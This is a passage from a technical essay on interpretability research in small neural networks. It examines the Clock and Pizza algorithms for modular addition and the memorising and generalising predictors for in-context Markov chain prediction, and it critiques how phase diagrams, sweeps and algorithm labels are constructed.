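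A more basic problem is that several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough that they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly, and each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also tested two candidate algorithms by intervention, and both passed perfectly. As they enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000.

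Some of this surplus comes from how freely researchers may match an algorithm's variables to the network's signals. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted match can align any network with any algorithm. They obtained perfect intervention scores even on untrained language models with random weights. The proof doesn't apply if the match must be linear, but that requirement assumes the network encodes the relevant information linearly.

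Circuit searches can also exaggerate differences. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that running a search on different kinds of input can return circuits that have different parts but are interchangeable. Two networks with different traced circuits may therefore belong to the same phase. A label on the map is safest when outputs, readouts and interventions all support it, as they do for Gibson and colleagues' four phases.

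### The sweep over attention rate and width

To move gradually from Model A to Model B, Zhong and colleagues changed the attention weights of every head to

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J$$

Here $M$ is the matrix of learned attention weights, $J$ is a matrix of ones and $\alpha$ is the attention rate. At $\alpha = 0$ the head adds its two inputs instead of averaging them, but later weights can absorb this factor of two. The Clock uses a product of the inputs, and the term in the head's output that supplies this product shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$. A network can compensate with larger weights, but weight decay penalises them.

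They ran three sets of experiments, drawing the attention rate at random between 0 and 1 in each. The first set used single-layer transformers of width 128. The second also varied the width, drawing it uniformly on a logarithmic scale between 32 and 512. The third used two, three or four layers at width 128. Each run trained on 80% of the 3,481 sums for 20,000 passes, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 2. The whole project took 226 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor.

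At width 128, single-layer networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock as the attention rate rose. Zhong and colleagues drew the boundary by logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a label depends on the settings. They classified runs by whether gradient symmetricity exceeded 98% and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6. In general form, with $u$ for the width or its logarithm, the model is

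$$P(\text{Pizza}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \alpha + \beta_2 u)}}$$

and the boundary is the line where this probability is one half.

Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to switch to the Clock. Zhong and colleagues explain this by comparing attention with the linear layers (the matrix multiplications in the rest of the network). Attention makes the Clock more likely because it can multiply the inputs. Widening the network makes the linear layers more capable, but attention gains less because an attention weight remains a single number however long the vectors it multiplies.

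This explanation fits the pattern, but the sweep changed the size of the heads along with the number of neurons. Each of a network's four heads was a quarter as wide as the network, and the MLP had four times as many neurons as the network's width. Going from width 32 to 512 therefore enlarged each head from 8 to 128 dimensions and the MLP from 128 to 2,048 neurons. A sweep that changed only the number of neurons would test the explanation more directly.

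Zhong and colleagues tested whether a wide enough network would learn the Pizza even with ordinary attention, as it should if the boundary keeps rising with width. At width 1,024 they found one that did, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. They found it only "after several tries", so the result shows that the Pizza is possible at that width but not that it is typical.

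Zhong and colleagues describe the boundary as almost linear, but a regression of this form always gives a straight line, so the fit is no evidence of the boundary's true shape. They also call the transition sharp in one place and continuous in another. The regression could settle which description is better, because the fitted probability falls from 90% to 10% over a range of $4.4/|\beta_1|$ in the attention rate. A map that shades this range is more informative than one that shows only the line.

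### The runs missing from the map

The main diagram shows only runs that reached 100% validation accuracy, as most did, and passed the 99.5% circularity test. Only 34.31% of the single-layer transformers were circular, so the diagram leaves out about two-thirds of them. The equivalent plot for deeper networks leaves out around nine in ten.

The filter is strict partly because circularity is an average over four components. A network fails if a second frequency accounts for just 3% of one component, even if the other three are perfect waves.

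The filter selects runs by what they learned, which varies with the settings, so the omissions are uneven and do more harm than even ones would. Zhong and colleagues saw non-circular networks at low attention rates, where the map shows the Pizza, and more often in deeper networks. If 20 of 100 runs at some setting pass the filter and 18 of those are Pizzas, the map will show an almost pure Pizza region, although only 18% of the networks trained there are known to use the Pizza. The boundary applies only to circular networks, so the chance of getting one should be plotted separately.

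Some evidence suggests that the filter doesn't create the boundary. Zhong and colleagues repeated the single-layer sweep with separate embeddings for the two inputs, and again with an equals sign added to the input. Circularity is not well defined in those variants, so they plotted every successful run and still saw the change from Pizza to Clock.

Excluding runs is legitimate if the rule doesn't depend on the quantity under study. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which measures how readable a language model's internals are, excluded three of its eight seeds because they trained badly. Their perplexities (a measure of prediction error) were 21.6 or more, while the other five scored between 19.0 and 19.7. The paper made this exclusion before computing any measure of readability, and it still lists the three seeds because broken models can look deceptively readable. A map can likewise show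 every run and give failed and unlabelled networks their own colours.

### Designing a sweep

The mapping starts with a pilot to find settings at which networks learn the task at all. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) uses several hundred trial runs per experiment and drops the ranges of settings in which networks consistently fail. On one hard task, some networks succeeded and others failed completely early on. With only one seed per setting, a researcher could have discarded a workable range or kept a poor one.

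Random sampling works well for finding an unknown boundary, because every run tests a new value of each setting and a regression can pool neighbouring runs. It is less suited to measuring what happens at a given point, because with only one run there, a Pizza network surrounded by Clock networks might be due to the seed or to a small Pizza region in the map. A grid with repeated seeds can distinguish the two, and standard binomial formulas give the number of seeds needed.

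| Seeds per point | Standard error if two algorithms are equally common | Largest share a second algorithm could have if no run shows it (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not measurable | 95% |
| 5 | 22 points | 45% |
| 16 | 13 points | 17% |
| 64 | 6 points | 5% |

Five matching seeds are thus weak evidence that a point isn't mixed. Gibson and colleagues used 16 seeds to locate one of their boundaries and 64 at a single setting close to it, where seeds split between two outcomes. Concentrating runs near the boundary saves computing. On a grid of 100 points, using 64 seeds everywhere would take 6,400 runs. Using 64 seeds at the 20 points nearest the boundary and 5 at the others takes 1,680 runs, or about two weeks on one graphics processor at 12 minutes per run.

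Researchers should fix the seeds in advance, so that nobody can keep adding runs until the map looks clean. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) does this and uses the same seed on both sides of each comparison. Sharing seeds works along the attention-rate axis but less well for width, because networks of different widths can't have the same initial weights.

The learning rate is harder to handle. Zhong and colleagues kept it fixed, so some of the apparent effect of width could come from a rate that suits some widths better than others. *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports training the networks with ordinary attention at three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of those with uniform attention, so a difference between the groups could come from the attention type, the learning rate or the weight decay. The practical course is to draw part of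 the map twice, once with a fixed rate and once with the rate retuned at each width. If the boundary moves, the map needs a separate axis for the learning rate.

Retuning should use separate seeds, and it should rely on accuracy or loss, never the readouts, because tuning on the readouts would favour the expected algorithm. *Voltic* (2026), a comparison of memory architectures, marks the seed used for tuning and reports it alongside four fresh ones. It also includes a second search over learning rates for a transformer that had done unexpectedly badly, which is a sensible check before attributing a poor result to the architecture.

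Training has to continue until the labels settle, which can be long after accuracy reaches 100%. In a network with ordinary attention, Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually disappeared, so stopping sooner could enlarge the Pizza region. Saving copies of each network during training and labelling all of them shows whether the boundary is still moving. Sometimes the boundary won't settle within any practical training run. Gibson and colleagues struggled to locate the boundary above which networks never memorise, because the loss kept falling slowly and a network that still generalised might have switched to memorising later.

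Thresholds need the same scrutiny. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range of distance irrelevance for the Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for the Clock, but they used a cut-off of 0.6 to fit the boundary. A run at 0.5 would count as a Clock with a cut-off of 0.4 and as a Pizza with 0.6. To count as a Pizza, a run needs distance to explain at least about 84% of the variance in the correct logits at the 0.4 cut-off, but only about 64% at 0.6. Gibson and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.45 for their induction-head readout, but few of their networks scored near the middle, so another choice would have changed little. A histogram of the readout shows whether the choice of cut-off matters. If there is no gap between the groups, the map should show the readout as a continuous shade and the boundary for several cut-offs.

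An intermediate score can also come from a network that mixes algorithms. If half of a network's circles work as Clocks and half as Pizzas, the whole network may score in the middle, just as it would if every circle did something in between. Scoring each circle in isolation distinguishes the two cases, although isolating a circle also removes any useful interaction with the others. The map can then show the share of circles that use each algorithm instead of labeling a mixed network as a Clock or a Pizza.

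## Checking that two phases are different algorithms

A reproducible boundary can still separate networks that run the same algorithm, because a readout may respond to some other difference between them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) re-examines a report by Furuta and colleagues that transformers trained on modular multiplication use waves of every frequency, whereas those trained on modular addition use only a few. This suggested different algorithms. But multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime amounts to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every non-zero number is a power of 3, and 2 × 6 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 5. A single wave along the exponents looks like a mixture of many waves when the numbers are in their usual order. Nguyen concludes that the reported difference came from the method of measurement.

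The Clock and the Pizza may be a similar case. Zhong and colleagues drew a boundary between them, but two papers from overlapping teams argue that networks on both sides run the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues describe an overall strategy that the networks share, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* compares the networks' first-layer activations.

### A shared strategy based on remainders

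The Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us replace arithmetic modulo a large number with arithmetic modulo its factors. For example, to add 45 and 56 modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, we can add their remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately. Modulo 7, the remainders are 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Modulo 13, they are 6 and 4, which add up to 10. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13 is 10, which matches 45 + 56 = 101 = 91 + 10. The theorem guarantees that exactly one number in this range fits both remainders, because 7 and 13 have no common divisor greater than 1.

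A neuron can pick out one of these lists with a wave. Over 91 numbers, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 numbers, so it has the same value at 3, 10 and 17. With 59 numbers, no wave can repeat exactly like this, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a set of numbers at which a wave has nearly the same value. One group of neurons in Model A, the Pizza network, has frequency 15. Since 4 × 15 is 60, one more than 59, its wave almost repeats every four numbers. If it peaks at 20 with a value of 1, it is 0.99 at 16 and 24 and 0.98 at 12 and 28. The wave for each frequency is high on a different set, and when the network adds up the scores, the correct answer gets the highest total. McCracken and colleagues call this strategy the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

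Their best evidence comes from replacing each first-layer neuron's input with a fitted sum of one wave in *a* and one wave in *b*. They tested ten seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, and accuracy stayed at 100% for most combinations, including in networks with ordinary attention. This is hard to reconcile with the Clock, in which attention multiplies the inputs before they reach the first MLP layer.

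The remainder account itself explains less. A wave of this kind is positive at 29 of the 59 numbers, so one neuron narrows down the possible numbers much less than an exact remainder does. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple ReLU neurons activate on approximate cosets, but they note that any neuron following a wave satisfies the theorem. The evidence that networks tend to learn exact remainders is also mixed. Networks trained modulo 66 more often learned frequencies that divide the numbers exactly, but over 100,000 seeds, MLPs trained modulo 91 learned every frequency about equally often, as did those trained modulo 89, a prime.

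The Clock and Pizza formulas already shared this strategy, since both score the candidates at several frequencies and add the scores. McCracken and colleagues accept that networks sharing it can have "very different pizza or clock circuits". They compare it to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the word "algorithm", which Zhong and colleagues apply to how a network handles one frequency and McCracken and colleagues apply to the whole network's strategy.

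McCracken and colleagues also offer an explanation for the non-circular networks that Zhong and colleagues left out of their main map. In a network trained modulo 91, they found that plotting two principal components against each other gives a circle if the components have the same frequency and a looping curve if they don't, so the curves can appear even in a network that uses ordinary circles. This doesn't explain why so many runs failed the circularity test, because the test scores each component separately and isn't affected by how they are paired.

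### Discs and tori

*On the geometry and topology of representations* works with what McCracken and colleagues call a simple neuron. Before ReLU, its value is

$$N(a,b) = \cos(wa + \varphi_L) + \cos(wb + \varphi_R)$$

where the phases $\varphi_L$ and $\varphi_R$ shift the two waves. The paper proves that the phases of all the neurons with a given frequency determine the shape of their joint activations. Suppose each neuron's two phases are equal, with $\varphi_L = \varphi_R = \varphi$. Then

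$$N(a,b) = (\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\varphi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\varphi$$

Every neuron in the group combines the same two numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the two embeddings. Plotted for all pairs of inputs, these coordinates fill a disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do. If the phases are independent, the neurons instead combine the four numbers $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$, which trace out a torus. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together projects the torus onto the disc.

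The projection discards the order of the inputs, which does no harm because addition doesn't depend on it. With 59 numbers, each of the 3,481 pairs has its own position on the torus, but the pairs share 1,770 positions on the disc because (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*) coincide. The disc also has the Pizza's weakness with nearly opposite inputs, which the torus doesn't have because all its points are equally far from its centre.

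The torus explains results that Zhong and colleagues had left unexplained. Their networks that received the embeddings side by side had very high distance irrelevance, and one that they examined had logits similar to the Clock's but not the same.

Trained networks can lie between the disc and the torus, although the theorem makes the two look like separate types. If a neuron's phases differ by $2\delta$, the share of its variance outside the disc is $\sin^2\delta$, averaged over the neuron's overall phase. A difference of 10° puts less than 1% outside, but the theorem still counts this case as a torus. A difference of 60° puts a quarter outside, and unrelated phases put half outside.

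The theorem also can't show that networks never multiply their inputs, because it assumes simple neurons, which contain no products of the inputs. The Clock needs $\cos(w(a+b))$, which does contain such products. *On the geometry and topology of representations* acknowledges that its assumptions exclude the Clock, so the argument depends on whether trained neurons are simple.

### What the activations show

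The most direct evidence comes from Model B, the network that Zhong and colleagues released as a Clock. Two principal components explain more than 99% of the variance in its group of neurons with frequency 21. That alone would not rule out a Clock, whose circle is also two-dimensional. But a Clock would put every pair of inputs on that circle, whereas Model B's points fill the disc inside it, almost exactly as Model A's do.

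To find out whether this is typical, *On the geometry and topology of representations* trained 703 networks of each of four types. Two types were transformers, one with uniform attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two had no attention. MLP-Add adds the two embeddings, and MLP-Concat places them side by side. For each neuron, it recorded the pair of inputs that activated the neuron most strongly. In a simple neuron with equal phases, this pair has $a = b$.

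The paper compares the resulting distributions using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This measure asks whether points drawn from the same distribution are more alike than points drawn from different ones:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ come from $P$, $y$ and $y'$ come from $Q$, and $k$ is a similarity score near 1 for neighbouring points and near 0 for distant ones. The MMD is zero when the distributions are identical. The table gives the results from the paper's appendix, for the strongest activation and for the centre of mass of each neuron's activity.

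| Networks compared | MMD, strongest activation | MMD, centre of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| MLP-Add and uniform attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| MLP-Add and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| MLP-Concat and uniform attention | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| MLP-Concat and ordinary attention | 0.172 | 0.195 |

For the two attention types, the main text gives slightly lower values, 0.024 and 0.018. With either set of values, the two types are much closer to each other than to the networks without attention. Values for different pairs are only roughly comparable, because the analysis sets the scale of $k$ separately for each pair. The difference between the two attention types is still statistically significant, but with samples of 20,000 points, even a very small difference can be significant.

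It is less clear how closely the transformers resemble MLP-Add. Another measure in the paper is the distance of each neuron's centre of mass from the line $a = b$. On this measure, the MMD between the attention types is only 0.05, but both are farther from MLP-Add (0.77 and 0.75) than from MLP-Concat (0.70 and 0.64). This is partly because MLP-Add's neurons lie exactly on the line, so any spread counts as a large difference.

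The paper also counts holes in the shapes, using 100 seeds for each type of network at each depth from one to three layers. A circle has one loop, a torus has two loops and an enclosed void, and a disc has none of these. The first layers of MLP-Add and both transformers were mostly discs, and those of MLP-Concat were tori. This test is weaker evidence for a disc than for a torus, because a line or a shapeless blob has no holes either. The method also misses small holes, and a check by hand showed that some logits it had classed as discs were rings.

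### Where the measurements conflict

The older readouts give different results for the same networks. On gradient symmetricity, the MMD between the two attention types is 0.78, not far below the 0.97 between ordinary attention and MLP-Add. On distance irrelevance, both attention types are more than 0.7 from MLP-Add, much farther than they are from each other. In its appendix, *On the geometry and topology of representations* describes the two attention types as very close on all metrics, which doesn't fit the 0.78. It also describes them there as "far from vector addition", although it argues in the main text that their first layers contain the disc that vector addition produces.

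These results are compatible because they concern different parts of the computation. The disc describes the values that reach the first MLP layer for the 3,481 possible inputs. Gradient symmetricity also reflects how the attention weights would respond to a small change in the embeddings. Model B scores 33%, but it would score close to 100% if it simply added its embeddings, so it produces nearly the same disc through a different computation.

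Zhong and colleagues also distinguished the two models using circle isolation, where only Model A's errors depended on the distance between the inputs. Anyone who argues that Model B runs the Pizza algorithm has to explain this difference.

The small part of the variance outside the disc might be enough to do so. For the most nearly opposite inputs, the disc signal shrinks to about 4% of its typical size. A remainder with 1% of the variance is typically about 10% of that size, since size goes with the square root of variance. The remainder could then be larger than the disc signal for the inputs on which the Pizza fails, yet hardly show up in an average over all inputs.

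*On the geometry and topology of representations* reports that in networks with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons respond partly to the sum $a + b$, as a Clock's would. The paper interprets this as attention acting as a weak non-linearity. These neurons might make the logits less dependent on distance, but this is not known. The intervention by McCracken and colleagues shows that networks can usually answer correctly without them, but accuracy is a poor test of such changes in the logits.

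A more ordinary explanation is that a secondary wave hides the dependence on distance, as Yip and colleagues found in a network with uniform attention. But isolating a circle removes waves carried by other circles in the embeddings, so this may not explain Model B's behaviour after isolation.

Another complication is that the two attention types were trained with different learning rates and weight decay. Different settings would normally make the two groups less alike, so if anything this strengthens the finding that they are similar. But the differences in settings could also have cancelled out an effect of attention, and only a comparison with matched settings would rule that out.

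The 703 networks of each type also differ from those on the original map. They have 1,024 MLP neurons, twice as many as Zhong and colleagues' networks of width 128, and were trained with a different form of weight decay. Because the boundary moves to higher attention rates in wider networks, the newer networks may come from a part of the map where the Pizza is more common. They all have an attention rate of either 0 or 1, so they can't show what happens at the boundary.

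### What each side can still claim

The evidence for a single algorithm is strong for the first layer. In every type of transformer tested, most first-layer neurons add a wave in one input to a wave in the other, and Model B contains a disc that the Clock formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues had labelled Model B a Clock because it resembled a network that earlier work had described as a Clock, and because it lacked the Pizza's symmetry and dependence on distance. They had not shown that its attention multiplies the inputs, so "not a typical Pizza" would have been a safer label.

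Zhong and colleagues can still claim that changing the attention rate changes the networks, because their readouts shift across the boundary and isolating circles produces different errors in Models A and B. They define the Pizza by its logits, so a disc in the first layer is not enough to make Model B a Pizza by their definition.

*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, comes close to a compromise. It reports Pizza-like neurons in the first layer of both kinds of transformer and Clock-like terms in later layers and the logits. The Clock-like terms in the logits are weak evidence, however, because any network that scores candidates by the angle of $a + b$ must have them.

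The broader claim of universality is harder to support. *On the geometry and topology of representations* proposes that networks learn either the torus or a linear projection of it. This excludes the Clock's circle in the first layer, but it is too broad to establish that two networks run the same algorithm. For example, one projection of the torus keeps $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$ and discards *b*, and no network could compute the sum from it. The paper also suggests that all the networks approximate the same map from the torus to a circle. Any correct network with circular embeddings and circular outputs does this, whatever its intermediate steps.

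### When two algorithms count as the same

Computer scientists have the same difficulty with ordinary programs, even though they can read every line. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* treats an algorithm as a set of programs that are essentially the same, and calls the choice of what belongs in the set subjective. The options range from treating every program as its own algorithm to treating all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm, which would make Quicksort and Mergesort, two ways to sort a list, identical. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that no precise rule captures the everyday notion, because people can reasonably disagree about particular cases. A 2025 paper with the same main title proposes a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no answer.

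Whether two trained networks use the same algorithm depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues refer to a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr, which separates the problem a system solves, the method it uses and the physical parts that carry out the method. They place the strategy they say networks share at the level of the problem. Networks that share this strategy can still use different methods, as Zhong and colleagues had claimed they do.

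| Level of description | Uniform attention | Ordinary attention | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | All correct | All correct | Yes |
| Overall strategy | Adds scores from several frequencies | Adds scores from several frequencies | Yes |
| First-layer activations | Disc | Mostly a disc, with a few neurons that respond to the sum | Nearly |
| Correct logits | Distance explains 97% of the variance (Model A) | Distance explains 28% (Model B) | No |
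| Route to the first layer | Fixed average of the inputs | Attention weights can vary with the inputs | No |

A map should therefore state which of these levels its labels refer to. A map of overall strategies would show one region for all these networks and a map of logit patterns would show two, and both maps could be correct.

The labels should also predict something that the readout doesn't contain. If a researcher labels networks by how much their logits depend on distance, finding that dependence again in the logits doesn't confirm the labels. A better check is to label the networks first and then add noise to their weights. Networks labelled as Pizzas, but not those labelled as Clocks, should make their first mistakes on inputs that are nearly opposite on their main circles.

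An intervention on attention would test the disputed step. In a trained network with ordinary attention, the researcher would replace each head's attention weights with their average over all inputs. This keeps any fixed preference for one input but removes the variation that multiplication depends on. If the network only adds its inputs, its logits should barely change. If it multiplies them, the part of the logits that doesn't depend on distance should shrink, and errors should appear among nearly opposite inputs. Testing networks from both sides of the boundary would show whether it marks a change in how the networks combine their inputs. If it doesn't, the regions should be named after the readout, for example "strong distance dependence" and "weak distance dependence".

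## Varying the data: memorising and generalising in context

The candidate algorithms for sequence prediction can give different answers, unlike the Clock and the Pizza. The task also lets researchers vary the training data instead of the network. Park and colleagues' diagram has the number of distinct data sources on one axis and training time on the other.

### Markov chains and four ways to predict them

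In a Markov chain, each symbol depends only on the one before it. A transition matrix lists the probabilities of moving from each symbol to the next. Here is one for three symbols:

| Current symbol | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

This chain mostly runs A, B, C, A, B, C. Unigram statistics are the frequencies of single symbols, which here are one third each in the long run. Bigram statistics are the frequencies of neighbouring pairs, such as how often B follows A. A chain that mostly runs backwards (A, C, B) has the same unigram statistics but different bigram statistics.

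Park and colleagues drew between 4 and 2,048 random chains with ten symbols each and kept that set fixed throughout a run. The number of chains is the data diversity. For each training sequence, they picked a chain from the set and used it to generate a new sequence of 512 symbols, which a two-layer transformer of width 64 learned to predict one symbol at a time. The network almost never saw the same sequence twice, so it could memorise the chains but not the sequences. They tested the network on new sequences from the training chains and on sequences from newly drawn chains.

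Nothing in a sequence names the chain behind it, so the network has to work from the context. Suppose the context is $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and ends in symbol $i$. A memorising predictor weights each training chain by how well it explains the context, then averages the chains' transition probabilities:

$$P(\text{next} = j) \propto \sum_n p_n\, L_n\, T_n(i,j)$$

Here $T_n$ is the transition matrix of chain $n$, and $p_n$ is the probability of picking that chain in training. The likelihood $L_n$ has a unigram and a bigram version:

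$$L_n^{\text{unigram}} = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \pi_n(x_s), \qquad L_n^{\text{bigram}} = \prod_{s=2}^{t} T_n(x_{s-1}, x_s)$$

where $\pi_n(x)$ is the long-run frequency of symbol $x$ in chain $n$. The unigram version uses symbol frequencies only to identify the chain. It still predicts with the full transition matrix.

A generalising predictor ignores the training chains and counts what is in the context:

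$$P_{\text{unigram}}(j) = \frac{c_j}{t}, \qquad P_{\text{bigram}}(j) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{c_i + k}$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of times $j$ appears, $c_{ij}$ the number of times $j$ follows $i$, $c_i$ the number of earlier occurrences of $i$, and $k$ the number of symbols. The added 1 and $k$ keep unseen pairs from having zero probability.

Suppose the training set contains only the forward chain above and its backward counterpart. The table gives each predictor's probability that B comes next.

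| Predictor | After A B C A B C A | After A B A B A B A |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram memorising | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Bigram memorising | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Unigram generalising | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Bigram generalising | 0.60 | 0.67 |

After the first context, the bigram memorising predictor has identified the forward chain and gives that chain's exact probability. The second context alternates between A and B, which neither training chain tends to do. Both chains give this sequence the same low probability, so the memorising predictors stay at 0.45 however long the alternation continues, while the bigram generalising predictor approaches 1.

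With ten symbols, a longer context can even make a memorising predictor worse on new chains, because it leads the predictor to settle on the training chain closest to the new one. Park and colleagues found that this closest chain is usually a poorer guide than the average of all the training chains.

Different papers have different names for the four predictors:

| Name used here | Park and colleagues | Gibson and colleagues |
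|---|---|---|
| Unigram memorising | Uni-Ret (retrieval) | 1-Mem |
| Bigram memorising | Bi-Ret | 2-Mem |
| Unigram generalising | Uni-Inf (inference) | 1-Gen |
| Bigram generalising | Bi-Inf | 2-Gen |

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that the same division appears in other tasks under different names. Their memorising predictor is the best possible if only the training tasks can occur, and their generalising predictor is the best possible if any task from the underlying distribution can occur. In linear regression these are called "dMMSE" and "ridge". In classification they are called "in-weights" and "in-context" learning, which is confusing because both read the context without changing the weights, and so both count as in-context learning by the usual definition.

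### Labelling the networks

Park and colleagues used two tests to sort the networks. Shuffling a context preserves its unigram statistics but scrambles its pairs, so it should hurt only a network that relies on pairs. They measured the damage as

$$U = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\hat T_{\text{shuffled}} \,\|\, T^*) - \mathrm{KL}(\hat T \,\|\, T^*)}{\mathrm{KL}(T_{\text{unigram}} \,\|\, T^*)}$$

where $T^*$ is the true transition matrix and $\hat T$ is the matrix of the network's own predictions, with one row for each possible final symbol. The denominator is the error from always predicting the long-run frequencies. The score is limited to the range from 0 to 1.

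The other test shows whether the network leans towards the chains it was trained on. They gave it a sequence from a new chain and compared its predictions with the training chains and with an equally large set of fresh random chains:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\min_{T \in \text{training}} \mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, \hat T)}{\min_{T \in \text{random}} \mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, \hat T)}$$

A network with no memory of the training chains should be about equally close to both sets, giving an $R$ near 0, while one that reproduces a training chain exactly has an $R$ of 1. Together, $U$ and $R$ divide the diagram into four regions, and in each region the network's outputs were close to the matching predictor's.

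Near a boundary a network may not match any single predictor, so Park and colleagues also fitted its outputs as a weighted mixture of all four:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(p_{\text{model}} - \sum_a w_a\, p_a\Big)^2\right], \qquad w_a \ge 0,\quad \sum_a w_a = 1$$

They call this linear interpolation of algorithms. The leftover error was around 0.001 over most of the diagram and about 0.005 at the boundaries, where the networks departed slightly from a simple mixture.

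A flexible enough fit can find patterns in anything, so they repeated it with four arbitrary predictors, one of which always predicted the same symbol. The weights then stayed roughly constant through training, and no phases appeared. When they fitted all eight predictors together, the arbitrary ones got almost no weight. These controls show that the fitting procedure doesn't create the phases, although it could still misidentify an unlisted algorithm as one of the original four algorithms.

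As a harder test, Park and colleagues used the mixture to predict how networks would do on new chains. They fitted the weights on the four predictors using only sequences from the training chains, then kept those weights fixed for the new chains. The predictions closely matched the network's actual error, both when the error dropped suddenly and when it slowly rose again. This is better evidence than the fit itself, because the weights were not fitted to the new chains.

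The prediction was always slightly too pessimistic. They suggest this may be because the network uses its memorising circuit more on sequences it recognises. The weights would then depend on the input as well as on the network. They also found that, with 32 training chains, some networks behaved like the bigram memorising predictor on short contexts and like the unigram generalising predictor on long ones. A point on the map therefore describes behaviour at a particular context length, which was 400 symbols in most of their tests.

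### The diagram over diversity and training time

Because training time is one of the axes, a single run traces a line across the diagram and can pass through several phases.

| Training chains | Phases in order |
|---|---|
| 4 | Unigram generalising, unigram memorising, bigram memorising |
| 64 | Unigram generalising, bigram generalising, bigram memorising |
| 2,048 | Unigram generalising, bigram generalising |

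With 64 chains or more, the bigram generalising phase began abruptly after about 600 steps, when an induction head formed. The timing hardly depended on the number of chains. With 2,048 chains, the network was still in that phase when training ended, after about 108,000 steps.

In the middle of the range, generalisation appeared and later faded. With 64 chains, the network began to drift back towards memorising after about 1,000 steps. Park and colleagues illustrate the change with the repeating sequence 0, 1, 2, which a random chain would almost never produce. During the bigram generalising phase, a network continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. After more training, it switched to predicting from the training chain with the most similar transitions, and its accuracy fell to one third. The error on training chains kept falling, so the training loss alone would not have revealed the change.

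Gibson and colleagues reproduced the diagram with sequences half as long and up to a million training steps. They put the lower edge of the middle range at about 94 chains, below which networks went straight from unigram generalising to memorising. Extrapolating from how long generalisation lasted with fewer chains, they estimate the upper edge, beyond which a network would never memorise, at about 7,000 chains. If this estimate also holds roughly for Park and colleagues' settings, their network with 2,048 chains would have gone back to memorising too, given enough training.

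The boundaries also differ in sharpness. Gibson and colleagues found an abrupt switch from unigram to bigram generalising, but a gradual one from unigram to bigram memorising.

### Where the diversity threshold came from

The idea of a threshold in data diversity goes back to *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The context contains example inputs $x$ with outputs $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise, and the network must predict the output for another input. The memorising predictor averages the training tasks' values of $w$, weighted by how well each fits the examples. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which estimates $w$ from the examples alone, with a mild pull towards zero.

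They located the threshold by giving networks more training data without adding tasks. The extra data moved a network towards the memorising predictor if the number of tasks was below the threshold, and towards ridge regression if it was above, even though memorising would then have given a lower training loss. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for a network with eight layers and a width of 128, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for one with four layers and a width of 64.

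Defined this way, the threshold is closer to the upper edge of Gibson and colleagues' middle range than to the lower one, because it concerns whether more training eventually leads to memorising. Raventós and colleagues also saw generalisation fade in the smaller network, whose predictions below the threshold approached ridge regression and then moved away.

Wurgaft and colleagues found the same split between memorising and generalising, and the same fading, in regression, in classification and in a simplified version of the Markov task. In the simplified version, the network sees balls drawn from one of many urns and estimates the mix of colours. The order of the balls carries no information, so there is no separate bigram phase. They placed each network on a scale from 0 to 1 using the distances $d$ between its predictions $h$ and those of the generalising predictor $G$ and the memorising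 predictor $M$:

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

The score is 0 when the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 when it matches the memorising one. A network equally far from both gets 0.5 even if it resembles neither, so Wurgaft and colleagues also report the absolute distances.

### Changing the network and the task

Park and colleagues changed one setting at a time and redrew the diagram after each change. The table shows how many chains a network needed before the bigram generalising phase appeared.

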